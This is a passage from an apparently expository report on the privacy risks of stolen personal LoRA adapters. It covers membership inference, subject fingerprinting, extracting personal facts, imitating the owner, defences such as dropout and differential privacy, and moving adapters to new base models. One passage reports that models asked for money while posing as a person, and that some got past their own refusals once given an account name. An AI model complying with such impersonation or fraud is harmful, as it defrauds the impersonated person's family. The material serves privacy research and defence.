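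The amount of further training doesn't predict the loss in performance well either. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical papers, then product reviews, then computer science papers, then news, and tested the original adapter after each stage. The adapter always did worse than on its original base model but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after the last, when the model had received the most further training.

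**Base and instruction-tuned versions.** Developers often publish two versions of a model, one straight after pre-training and one after further training to follow instructions. Both have the same matrix shapes, so an adapter for one loads on the other without an error. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the two versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their internal states were similar on web text but much less similar in the later layers on instruction prompts, which corresponds to the last row of the greeting table.

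In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on behaviour. They trained adapters on documents describing a habit, such as concern for animal welfare, and had a grader model score how strongly the answers showed the habit.

| Instruction-tuned model | No adapter | Adapter trained on the pre-trained version | Adapter trained on this version |
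|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.5 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.2 | 42.5 | 74.6 |

The mismatched adapter produced about 80% of the increase on Qwen and about a third on Llama. Adapters trained on conversations did worse at their normal strength. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters on examples of bad medical and financial advice, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. An adapter trained on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B made 15% to 17% of answers harmful, while one moved over from the pre-trained version had almost no effect. At two and a half to three times its normal strength, the moved adapter reached 12% to 16%. Strength is a single number in the configuration file, so a thief who sees no effect can easily raise it.

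A thief who copies only the user directory from the Microsoft design lacks the shared subject adapters that the service combines with the personal one, so the stolen routing preferences have nothing to adjust. During personal training, Schneider and colleagues froze the subject adapters and used the base model as the reference for preferred and rejected answers. This suggests that much of the personal adapter's effect would survive on the base model alone, but they didn't test it.

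Those shared adapters may also be easy to get. They contain no user data, so a provider can release them, which Schneider and colleagues present as an advantage of their design. Several of the adapters were also trained largely on public data sets, including Alpaca and CodeAlpaca, so a thief could train rough substitutes.

### When the base is closed

Without W₀, the thief can't run the personalised model, but can still study the file. *Memorization* (2025) multiplied the matrices of an adapter that researchers had trained on a Llama model, rebuilding all 560 weight updates to see which layers had changed most. The calculation needs only A, B, α and r. A thief with several users' files can also measure how similar they are. Inferring facts about a person from these results is much harder than asking a running model.

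The thief's other option is to have someone else supply W₀. Tran and Yu describe servers that keep one base model in memory for many customers, each of whom brings an adapter. If a provider accepts uploaded adapters for a closed model, a thief could open an account, upload the stolen file, and talk to the victim's personalised model. The thief would have only black-box access to the model but would not need access to the victim's account.

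Hosting companies mostly offer adapter uploads for open models, so uploads for closed ones seem to be rare. Chen and colleagues note, however, that phone platforms load outside developers' adapters on their built-in models. A version check like Apple's prevents the file from loading on the wrong model, but it doesn't stop a thief from using it on another phone with the same system version, which has the same base model.

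Once the provider of a closed model retires and deletes a version, a stolen adapter for that version has no exact match left to run on. An adapter for an open model remains usable for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the public weights.

### A test an auditor could run

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of a copied personal adapter against the service it came from. Such a test would not be difficult, since an auditor would need only the owner's permission, a copy of the user directory, and a clean machine with no login to the service.

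1. Check the parts. *Audit Before You Merge*, a study of combining downloaded adapters, recommends confirming that the adapter names the right base and that its update is not close to zero. In *Audit Before You Merge*, two of four adapters for a Mistral model failed. The auditor should also match the tokenizer, prompt format and quantisation.
2. Choose prompts close to what the user does, and keep them separate from the training data. On general questions the adapter may change so little that every model looks alike.
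3. Run the same prompts through the original service, the clean copy with the stolen file, and the bare base model. For each token of a fixed set of answers, record the probabilities that each system gives. If the service returns only text, turn off random sampling and count matching answers.
4. Run the original service twice and measure how much it differs from itself. This is the noise floor.
5. Load another user's adapter on the clean copy. If it matches the service equally well, the agreement comes from the task and not from this person's file.

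With D for the average KL divergence between two systems, a simple score is

reuse = 1 − D(service, copy) / D(service, bare base)

A score of 1 means that the copy reproduces the service, and 0 means that it is no closer to the service than the bare base model is. If the service differs from the bare base model by 0.40 and from the copy by 0.02, the score is 0.95. When the service barely differs from the bare base model, the adapter has too little effect for the score to be informative.

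The auditor should set the pass mark before looking at the results. Schneider and colleagues used a similar comparison to check that deleting a user's directory restored the unpersonalised model, and accepted differences of up to twice the noise floor. On Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of cases passed. Only 17% would have passed if the limit had been equal to the noise floor, and 99% would have passed if it had been three times the noise floor.

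An average can also hide changes in individual answers, so the report should include the share of prompts on which the copy and the service disagree. For the Microsoft design, the auditor should repeat the test with and without the shared adapters, and once with only the steering vectors. Before concluding from a low score at normal strength that the file is safe, the auditor should try several higher strengths and the other published versions of the base model, as a thief would.

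## What can a thief learn about the user?

A thief with the adapter and the matching base model has white-box access to the personalised model. In their survey of personalised models, Liu and colleagues describe a separate module for each user as a way to preserve data privacy. This keeps one user's data out of the weights that other people use, but it doesn't protect that data from someone who has the user's adapter file.

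Most of the evidence comes from adapters that researchers trained on public data, such as news articles and exam questions. The main exception among the attacks is an experiment on imitation, in which researchers trained adapters on individual people's private messages. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, surveyed privacy protection for assistants that keep learning from one person. They knew of nine studies that directly tested such protection, and all nine tested it for the assistant's stored memory, not for trained weights.

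### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a given text was in the training data. The attacker must already have the text or be able to guess it. For instance, an employer who has received an anonymous complaint might check whether an employee's adapter was trained on it.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the text. For each token, the software takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the loss is the average of these numbers. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that a text was among them. But some texts have a low loss on any model. Comparing the personalised model with the base model removes much of this effect:

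score(x) = loss(base model, x) − loss(personalised model, x)

Suppose the base model has a loss of 0.5 on a birthday greeting and 4.0 on a sentence about a rare illness, while the personalised model has losses of 0.4 and 2.8. Personalisation lowered the loss by 1.2 on the sentence about the illness and by only 0.1 on the greeting, so the sentence about the illness looks more like a training text, even though the greeting has the lower loss under the personalised model. The thief can make this comparison with almost no extra effort, because running the adapter requires the base model anyway.

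Researchers usually measure such an attack by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran and colleagues tested fifteen attacks, five of which they improved by adding the comparison with the base model. They trained adapters for Llama-2 7B on 8,000 to 10,000 items for three passes, then tried to tell 512 of those items from 512 others of the same kind.

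| Training data | Loss alone | Loss compared with base | Best attack alone | Best attack compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.648 | 0.705 | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.530 | 0.583 | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.600 | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.775 |

Training texts tend to contain fewer tokens to which the model gives very low probabilities than other texts do. The best attack, Min-K%++, therefore uses only the lowest-probability tokens in a text, and adjusts each token's probability for how the model spread its probabilities across all possible tokens at that point.

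More passes over the training data make membership inference much easier. After ten passes, the best AUC was close to 1.0, especially on Llama-2. This happens because the model overfits, meaning it fits its training texts much better than other texts of the same kind. Ran and colleagues consider three passes realistic because the model's performance on new text has roughly peaked by then. A personal adapter may overfit sooner because one person's history can be as short as a few dozen items, but nobody seems to have measured this.

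An AUC of 0.77 doesn't let a thief be sure about any single text. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) also reports the share of training texts an attack finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of other texts. Averaged over eleven data sets, the strongest earlier attack found 5.2% of the training texts and the paper's new attack found 14.6%, while the AUC rose from 0.754 to 0.839. The new attack compares the fine-tuned model with the base model on many short stretches of text and counts how often the fine-tuned model predicts the text better. Counting keeps a few words that are common throughout the data set from dominating the result.

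Suppose a thief uses this attack on 1,000 sentences, ten of which were in the training data. At those rates, it would flag one or two of the ten and about ten of the other 990. Most flagged sentences would be false alarms, so the attack is better for checking a strong suspicion than for searching through guesses.

These tests compare training texts with other texts from the same source. With a personal adapter, the score should also be high for new texts in the owner's style, because the adapter makes that style more probable. It may therefore be easier to tell the owner's writing from a stranger's than to tell whether a particular message was in the training data. The employer with the anonymous complaint is more interested in who wrote it than in whether it was in the training data.

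The adapter's weights may also reveal how much data it was trained on. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) trained more than 2,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Adapters trained on fewer pictures had larger weight updates, probably because the model overfits small sets faster. By comparing a new adapter with 90 others whose training set sizes were known, they estimated how many pictures it was trained on, with an average error of 0.36 pictures for sets of one to six and 1.48 for sets of up to 50. If this worked on language models, a thief could estimate the length of the user's history, and so how much data there is to look for.

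### What is the adapter about?

A thief who isn't looking for a particular text could first try to identify the general subject of the training data. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters for a small Qwen model, two for each of 18 public data sets covering medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. Rane then trained a simple classifier on the adapters for 17 of the data sets and used it to predict the subject of the remaining two adapters. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

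| What the classifier used | Correct |
|---|---|
| Statistics of the adapter's weights | 42% |
| The model's internal states on 200 neutral prompts | 61% |
| The model's answers to those prompts | 64% |

The prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine," had nothing to do with the five subjects. The answers had at most 64 tokens, and the result was the same when Rane used only the text, without the model's probabilities. A thief with a stolen login session could therefore try this without the adapter file.

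The result for weights is too uncertain to rely on. The two adapters for each data set are not independent, and after Rane allowed for this, the plausible range ran from 19% to 64%, which includes chance level. The statistics also covered only the size of the weight changes, not their direction, so a better method might find more. A thief who has the base model doesn't need to use the weights alone.

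Rane could also identify which data set an adapter was trained on. When two adapters came from largely different samples of the same data set, the classifier matched them at least 98% of the time, against 5.6% by chance. If people's adapters were as distinctive, a thief could link an unnamed adapter from an old backup to a newer, named one. But the 18 data sets differ far more than the histories of two people who use the same assistant, so the match rate for people would probably be lower.

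A subject label also says little about a person. A "medical" adapter could belong to a doctor, a patient or a student.

### Getting a description in words

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method that trains an extra adapter to make a fine-tuned model generate written answers to questions about its own fine-tuning.

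The researchers first trained 4,760 small adapters. Each made the model bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained the interpreting adapter by loading it together with 4,660 of these, one at a time, and teaching the model to answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. They kept the other 100 for testing. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

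On Qwen3-4B, the interpreting adapter scored 4.76. Asking the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and having another model guess the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. A second interpreting adapter, which learned to state the headline behind a set of news stories, scored 4.22.

Neither interpreter worked on the other's task. The topic interpreter scored 1.25 on the news adapters, and the news interpreter scored 1.22 on the topic adapters, about the same as asking directly. When Goel and colleagues trained an interpreter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test adapters.

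To use this on a stolen file, a thief would have to invent thousands of people with known jobs, illnesses and habits, write a history for each, and train their adapters the way the service does. The training is feasible, since 5,000 adapters would take about 28 hours on one graphics card at the 20 seconds per adapter that the hypernetwork study measured for OPPU. But an interpreter trained on invented people might not work on a real person, whose adapter combines many habits and facts.

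A simpler method needs no collection of practice adapters. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the internal state at a middle layer for the first five tokens of each text, then averaged the difference between the two versions across all the texts. When they translated this average back into tokens, they got words connected with the fine-tuning data. When they scaled it up and added it to the model's internal state, as with a steering vector, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data even if the prompt was about something else.

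An AI agent used these results to try to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It could also send five prompts to the models. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of them, and also got many of the details for 30%. An agent without the results identified the broad purpose for 39% and many of the details for 1%, even with 50 prompts.

These models were trained on narrow data, such as documents repeating the same false facts about baking. Broad training on general chat left few traces or none. A personal adapter's training data can be narrow, such as someone's film tags, or much broader, such as a year of varied conversations. But some things recur throughout a person's conversations, such as a job or a chronic illness, and might leave traces like those Minder and colleagues found.

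### Exact text and personal facts

It is difficult to get a model fine-tuned with LoRA to reproduce its training text word for word. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, with ten passes over the data. They generated 1,000 texts from each model with an empty prompt and used plagiarism-detection software to compare them with the training papers. The software classed more than half of the texts as paraphrases after ordinary fine-tuning on data that contained every paper 20 times, but it found almost no copying of any kind after fine-tuning with LoRA.

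Texts from LoRA models mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.5 for similarity in meaning, on a scale where 0.8 indicates a close match. On patients' questions and doctors' replies, a LoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B produced fewer than five texts that scored above 0.8.

An empty prompt is a weak attack, however. A thief who knows the owner can instead prompt the model with "My doctor told me that my" and read the most probable continuations. Wang and Li acknowledge that more advanced attacks might extract more.

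Longer training can also increase how much an adapter memorises. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation in LoRA models after 20 passes over the data. Joining several examples into one long training sequence greatly reduced it, so ordinary choices in the training program can affect whether a thief can recover a text.

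An adapter file can also reveal facts about the user without reproducing any text. A PLUM adapter, for instance, is meant to recall the user's past chats, and a thief could ask it the same questions the owner can. The results on verbatim copying therefore offer little reassurance about this kind of adapter.

A thief might still be able to infer personal attributes such as age or occupation from an adapter that learns only style or preferences. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a related attack on 200 examples, without adapters. A language model received a user's question and the answer the user was given, and had to pick the user's attribute from several candidates. The question alone could reveal a non-trivial amount about the user. A thief wouldn't see the owner's questions, but could ask the model thousands of new ones with the stolen adapter loaded and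 look for a pattern in the answers.

Rane mentions earlier work that recovered overall statistics, such as patients' demographics, from models fine-tuned on medical data. If the training data is one person's history, these statistics describe that person. Nobody appears to have tested how accurately such methods work on a single user's adapter.

### Imitating the owner

There is direct evidence for imitation. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on the individual message histories of 12 people, with permission from everyone in the conversations. Then 114 participants who knew these people chatted for three minutes with either the real person or an imitation and judged which it was.

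Some imitations also had a memory system that looked up facts from the person's old messages. The prompted models received a sample of the person's chats and the same memory system, but no training.

| Who answered | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% |
| Adapter trained on 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% |
| Adapter trained on the full history, without memory | 42.1% |
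| Adapter trained on the full history, with memory | 44.4% |
| The real person | 70.5% |

Participants recognised the real person only about 70% of the time, so 42% is closer to a convincing imitation than it looks. The difference between the last two adapters is well within the margin of error, so a thief who copies the adapter but not the memory files still gets most of the ability to imitate the person. Memory did help when the conversation was about the person's own life, such as a favourite holiday.

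The participants were mostly computer science students in their early twenties. Those who rarely texted the person had trouble spotting the imitation, even if they were close friends or siblings. The most reliable way to expose it was to ask about something current, such as where the person was at that moment; asking "Are you AI?" didn't work.

Shi and colleagues also found that every model they tried could ask for money while posing as someone. Some models refused when directly told to do this, but did it after being given an account name for payments. A thief could use a stolen adapter to pose as its owner and ask the owner's family for money.

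Anyone with enough of a person's public posts can train such an adapter without stealing it. The training cost less than $5, and *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) argues that accurate imitation of a person's writing is already possible at scale. A stolen adapter is most useful against people who write mainly in private, because the thief could not otherwise imitate their style.

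It is less clear whether an imitation would fool software that checks authorship. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite texts in the style of particular authors, but the rewritten texts did not fool the software. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier study in which more elaborate attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time. Zeng and Nini's result may understate what a thief could do, because they used only prompts, and in *IMPersona* the trained adapters were much better than prompts at fooling people.

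### Leaving less in the file

A provider can change the training so that a stolen file reveals less about the user. Ran and colleagues tested several such changes on Llama-2. The table shows the AUC of the best membership attack, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| No adapter on the gate layers | 0.685 | 0.672 | 0.710 |
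| No adapter on the gate or up layers | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.527 |

**Skipping layers.** The gate and up layers are two of the matrices that process each token after attention. Leaving them out of the adapter had little effect on how well the model learned news and conversations, but made it moderately worse at medical questions. An adapter that changes only attention matrices already leaves them out. On the news data, adapting just the query, key and value matrices gave an AUC of 0.597, compared with 0.765 for another adapter with about as many trained numbers. The 3.4 MB adapter described earlier changes only query and value matrices, so it may leak less than the adapters behind the headline figures.

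**Dropout** switches off a random share of the adapter's connections at each training step, which makes it harder for the adapter to fit individual texts. Ran and colleagues had to use a very high rate. Switching off 95% of the connections lowered the AUC by up to 0.154 and left the model about as useful as before. At 99%, the AUC for conversations fell to 0.543, but the model got worse. Wang and Li also found that dropout made generated texts less similar to the training data. Dropout adds almost no computation to training, so there is little reason not to use it. Weight decay, another common method against overfitting, made no difference to the attacks.

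An adapter with a **lower rank** has less room for details. *SOFT* (2025) found that higher ranks leak more, and *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation rises with rank and then levels off. But a low rank is not enough if the adapter's strength is high. In Wang and Li's tests on GPT-2, the configurations with the highest and lowest average similarity to the training data both had rank 4, but the one with the lowest similarity had half the strength setting and more dropout. A lower rank also did not hide the subject in Rane's study, where the classifier made the same guesses from the model's answers at ranks 8, 16 and 64.

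The provider can redact sensitive text before training by removing or disguising it. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that trains some adapters on the original data and others on a copy with private details masked or altered by noise. *SOFT* alters only selected training texts. An adapter can't memorise a phone number that was never in its training data. But masking does little to hide a writing style, and the remaining text can still imply what the masked words were. For example, frequent mentions of checking blood sugar before meals can suggest that the user has diabetes, even if that word is removed.

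**Mixing in unrelated text.** When Minder and colleagues mixed the training data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, their agent could no longer, on average, identify even the broad purpose of the models. How much the added text interfered with training varied by model. For one small Llama model, adding a tenth as much web text removed the traces, but the model also learned less of what they wanted to teach it. A personal adapter trained this way could learn less about the user's preferences.

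### Differential privacy and the single user

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. In its usual form, training limits how far any one record can move the weights and then adds random noise. The guarantee compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. For any set of possible outcomes O,

P(training on D gives a result in O) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a result in O) + δ

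A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the ε bound fails. Ignoring δ, including the record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10.

The formal guarantee at ε = 10 is very weak, yet the attacks in *LoRA-Leak* did scarcely better than guessing at that setting, and a much stricter ε of 0.1 helped little more. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern with test strings planted in the training data. The average leakage score for LoRA was 3.03 without differential privacy and 1.54 with it, whether ε was 8 or 0.1. The guarantee is weaker than the measured protection because it covers every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented, while the experiments cover only known ones.

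Differential privacy made the models worse. On news articles, the loss on new text rose from 1.098 to 1.223 at ε = 10, and training took 31 times as long. Ran and colleagues concluded that these effects made it impractical. It would probably do more damage to a personal adapter, because the noise has to hide the effect of any single record, and one record has more influence among 56 film tags than among 10,000 records. Noise strong enough to hide one tag also hides much of what the other 55 have in common.

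**One fact in many records.** The standard guarantee protects a single record, such as one message. People repeat themselves, so the same fact may appear in many messages. Lin and colleagues give the general conversion. If a fact appears in k records, ε becomes kε, and δ becomes

δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Suppose the provider trains with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001 for each message, and the user mentions an illness in 20 messages. For the illness, ε rises to 10 and δ to about 0.034, which raises the factor e^ε from 1.6 to 22,000. These are worst-case limits, and a method designed to protect the whole group of messages can do better. But the membership tests only check for single records, so their good results don't show that a fact repeated 20 times is safe.

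Retraining can increase the privacy loss. If a provider retrains the adapter every month on the same history, with fresh noise and ε = 1 each time, the simplest way of adding up the losses gives ε = 12 after a year for someone who sees every version. A thief could get several versions from old backups.

A provider that trains one model on many people's data can protect everything each person wrote by treating it as a single record. Training must then produce nearly the same model whether or not that person took part. The model can still be useful because it learns what the other people have in common.

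A personal adapter is trained on only one user's data, and Lin and colleagues point out that removing this user also removes what the training is meant to learn. Suppose that without the user's data, the assistant opens 10% of emails with "Hi", and the user wants it to open 90% that way. That is a ninefold increase, so under differential privacy ε must be at least 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, if δ is negligible. Setting ε to 0.1 would hide the user's data well, but the share could rise only to about 11%, so the adapter would be useless to the user.

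A more realistic aim is to protect particular facts and let the adapter learn the rest. Lin and colleagues describe a framework for this called Pufferfish. It compares what an observer would see if a secret, such as the user having diabetes, were true with what they would see if it were false. The adapter could still learn that the user likes short emails. To use it, the provider needs a model of how the illness shows up across the user's messages, including indirect signs such as meal times and appointments. The provider also has to choose the secrets in advance, and a thief may be interested in a different one.

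## Can the adapter be moved to a different base model?

An adapter can often be moved to a different base model, but not by copying the file. The thief needs both the old and new base models, and the method that works best is to train a new adapter to imitate the old personalised model. In the test closest to a theft, adapters moved this way kept most of what they had learned about how 19 people tag films. Nobody seems to have tested whether facts about a person are also kept.

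### Why the file does not simply load

The adapter's matrices have to fit the base model's. An adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has an A matrix that takes in 4,096 numbers, but the internal state of Llama-3.2-3B has only 3,072, so the software can't do the multiplication. A new model generation can also change the layers and vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24. As Chen and colleagues describe, three out of four attention layers in the new model are of a different type that lacks the query, key and value matrices the old adapter modifies. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, with new token numbers.

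Even when the shapes match, the numbers inside two models represent different things. In the greeting example, another developer's model might do exactly the same job but keep its two internal numbers in the opposite order. The text that produced (1, 2) in the original model would then produce (2, 1). The columns of W₀ are swapped too, so the base model still gives 3 for "Hi" and 4 for "Dear". But the user's A is still (−1, 1), which fits the old order, so it gives −1 instead of 1. The correction becomes (−2, 1), and "Dear" wins by 5 to 1. If the thief swaps the two numbers in A, "Hi" wins by 5 to 3, as it did on the original model.

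Real models have thousands of internal numbers, and separately trained models differ by more than a simple swap. One model may represent an idea using hundreds of numbers that represent other things in another model.

Parts of an adapter can fit a new base model and still have little effect. Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini, two generations of a Microsoft model, both have 32 layers of the same width, and three kinds of matrix have the same shape in both. When Chen and colleagues copied only the parts of people's film-tagging adapters that apply to those matrices to the newer model, just 107 of 2,555 predictions changed and accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points.

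### Converting the weights

Projection methods try to work out the equivalent of that swap from the two models' weights, without training or examples. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to ordinary adapters for language models. Here Wₛ is a weight matrix in the old (source) model, Wₜ is its counterpart in the new (target) model, and ΔWₛ is the adapter's correction, (α/r) · B · A.

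1. Break both matrices down with a singular value decomposition: Wₛ ≈ Uₛ Σₛ Vₛᵀ and Wₜ ≈ Uₜ Σₜ Vₜᵀ. Each column of V is a pattern, or direction, that the matrix responds to in its input. The matching column of U is what it outputs in response, and Σ lists the strengths of these responses from largest to smallest. The decomposition is "truncated" because it keeps only the strongest directions, 320 in these experiments.
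2. Find a matrix P that minimises ‖P Uₛ − Uₜ‖², the sum of the squared differences, and a matrix Q that does the same for Vₛ and Vₜ. This gives the aligned directions Ũ = P Uₛ and Ṽ = Q Vₛ.
3. Project the correction onto them: ΔWₜ = Ũ (Ũᵀ ΔWₛ Ṽ) Ṽᵀ.

As printed, the last formula works only if the two matrices have the same shape, because Ũ has the new model's dimensions and ΔWₛ has the old one's. A version that fits any shapes is

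ΔWₜ = Ũ (Uₛᵀ ΔWₛ Vₛ) Ṽᵀ

The bracketed part is a table of how strongly the adapter connects each input direction of the old model to each output direction. Multiplying by the outer matrices transfers this table to the new model.

P is unrestricted, so setting P = Uₜ Uₛᵀ makes the difference exactly zero and Ũ equal to Uₜ. In effect, the alignment pairs the strongest direction in the old model with the strongest in the new one, and so on down to the 320th, even though two directions at the same position can have unrelated functions.

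Xia and colleagues moved adapters among four small models and tested them on multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag questions require choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| New model | ARC-Challenge: no adapter | Trained on new model | Converted | HellaSwag: no adapter | Trained on new model | Converted |
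|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 56.6 | 60.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71.4 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.3 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.4 | 74.6 | 73.7 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 50.0 |

This is a weak test because an adapter trained directly on the new model added only about 0.8 points on average across all four question sets, so there was little improvement to carry over. Converted adapters added about 0.5 points on average, and nearly four-fifths of that came from two results, Llama and Gemma on ARC-Challenge. Direct training helped most on HellaSwag with Llama, where it added more than four points and the converted adapter added 0.1. A cruder method that only resized the matrices did almost as well as Cross-LoRA on an easier set of science questions, though not on ARC-Challenge.

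The cost is no obstacle to a thief. The conversion took about six minutes on one graphics card and nine on another.

LoRA-X and ProLoRA come from the same group at Qualcomm, which tested them mainly on image generators. *LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) changes how the adapter is trained. The adapter adjusts the strengths of up to 320 of a matrix's existing directions but can't add new ones, so the file is only 0.16 MB, against 34 MB for a rank-32 LoRA. To move the adapter to another base model, the software projects its correction onto the new model's directions and leaves out layers where the two models' directions overlap too little.

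A thief can't choose how the victim's adapter was trained, so ProLoRA is the more relevant method. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues designed it for ordinary LoRA files in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025). The method splits the correction into a part in the directions the old matrix uses and a part in its null space, the directions it ignores, then projects each part onto the corresponding space in the new model.

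Both papers include a test that moves an adapter for the BlueFire picture style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a slimmed-down version of the same model. The score measures picture quality and how well the picture matches the prompt.

| Adapter and method | Trained on the new model | Moved |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-X | 0.296 | 0.307 |
| Ordinary LoRA, moved with LoRA-X's projection | 0.315 | 0.247 |
| Ordinary LoRA, moved with ProLoRA | 0.315 | 0.306 |

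The new model scores 0.238 without any adapter, so LoRA-X's projection destroyed most of an ordinary LoRA's effect, while ProLoRA kept most of it. In another test, dropping the null-space part lost about half of the style. This is a further reason to doubt Cross-LoRA, which keeps only the old model's 320 strongest directions and assumes that an adapter has almost nothing outside them.

In one ProLoRA test that comes close to personal content, Farhadzadeh and colleagues trained adapters on photographs of particular things, such as one dog or one backpack. They then moved the adapters from the image generator SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. On a measure of likeness to the real object, SSD-1B scored 0.352 without an adapter, 0.501 with the converted one and 0.539 with one trained on SSD-1B itself. Conversion thus achieved about 80% of the gain from training on SSD-1B, in under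 five minutes of computing. But SSD-1B is closely related to SDXL because it was distilled from it. By the researchers' own measure, adapters are harder to move between the Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL families than within either.

The language tests of both methods are small and give little evidence about moving an adapter to a different model, because they used two stages of the same model, TinyLlama after 3 trillion and after 2.5 trillion tokens of training. For summarising chats, an ordinary LoRA scored 0.283 on word overlap both when trained directly and when moved with ProLoRA, compared with 0.262 when simply copied.

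Chen and colleagues also used a projection method, LoRASuite, to convert the personal film-tag adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini was right 8.9% of the time with the converted adapters and 26.3% of the time with no adapter. Chen and colleagues had to write their own version of the conversion because the released code didn't support these models, and they found that the published formula enlarged the corrections in the first layer about 600-fold. It damaged an adapter even when the source and target models were both Phi-3.5-mini. The result is therefore strong evidence against that formula but weaker evidence against projection in general.

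### Training a new adapter on the old model's answers

The other family of methods uses distillation, which trains a new adapter for the new base model on the old personalised model's answers rather than working from the old adapter's weights. The two models can have different shapes and vocabularies because the new adapter learns only from text or from the probabilities of a few fixed answers.

*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for companies that host customers' adapters but are not allowed to keep the customers' data. While the data is still available, the company trains a filter to distinguish real prompts from ones the old model generated. When the base model changes, the new model is given five real examples and writes more prompts like them. The filter discards those that look artificial. The old model with its adapter answers the rest, usually 250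 per task, and these answers become the training data for the new adapter.

Here are the scores, in per cent, for moving adapters from Llama-2-7B to Gemma-7B, a model from a different company.

| Task | Old model with adapter | New model, no adapter | New model with moved adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (27 tasks) | 43.3 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| Academic knowledge (57 subjects) | 45.9 | 60.5 | 61.1 |
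| Python programming | 27.2 | 37.9 | 48.7 |
| School mathematics | 19.6 | 40.6 | 42.3 |

Wang and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the scores in the last column are higher than those in the other two. This is the right comparison for a company that wants a good maths model, but it is weak evidence of what was transferred. Gemma without an adapter already did twice as well at maths as the old model with one, and training on 250 maths problems may help regardless of who wrote the answers. The reasoning puzzles are better evidence because the old adapter contained relevant knowledge that the new model lacked.

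A thief who has only the adapter couldn't run the filter, which needs the original training data. When the puzzle adapters were moved from Llama-2-7B to the larger Llama-2-13B, they scored 42.0% without the filter and 43.4% with it, compared with 37.9% for the new model alone. The thief would therefore still get about three-quarters of the gain. Using random Wikipedia text as prompts gave no improvement. The thief would also lack the five examples, but these only show what the task looks like, so someone who knows what the adapter is for could make them up. Each task took about ten hours on one graphics card.

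### How much of the person survives

A test of whether an adapter's personal content moves with it must use questions that different people answer differently, and must compare the moved adapter with a non-personal one for the same task.

Chen and colleagues did this in their November 2026 work on phones. Their system, Heirloom, is meant for an owner whose phone gets a new base model after the original training labels are gone. The old personalised model assigns each film description a probability for each of 15 tags. The phone stores these probabilities, removes the old model from memory, and trains a new adapter to match them. Training starts from a general tagging adapter, which the researchers trained on public data but a phone maker could supply.

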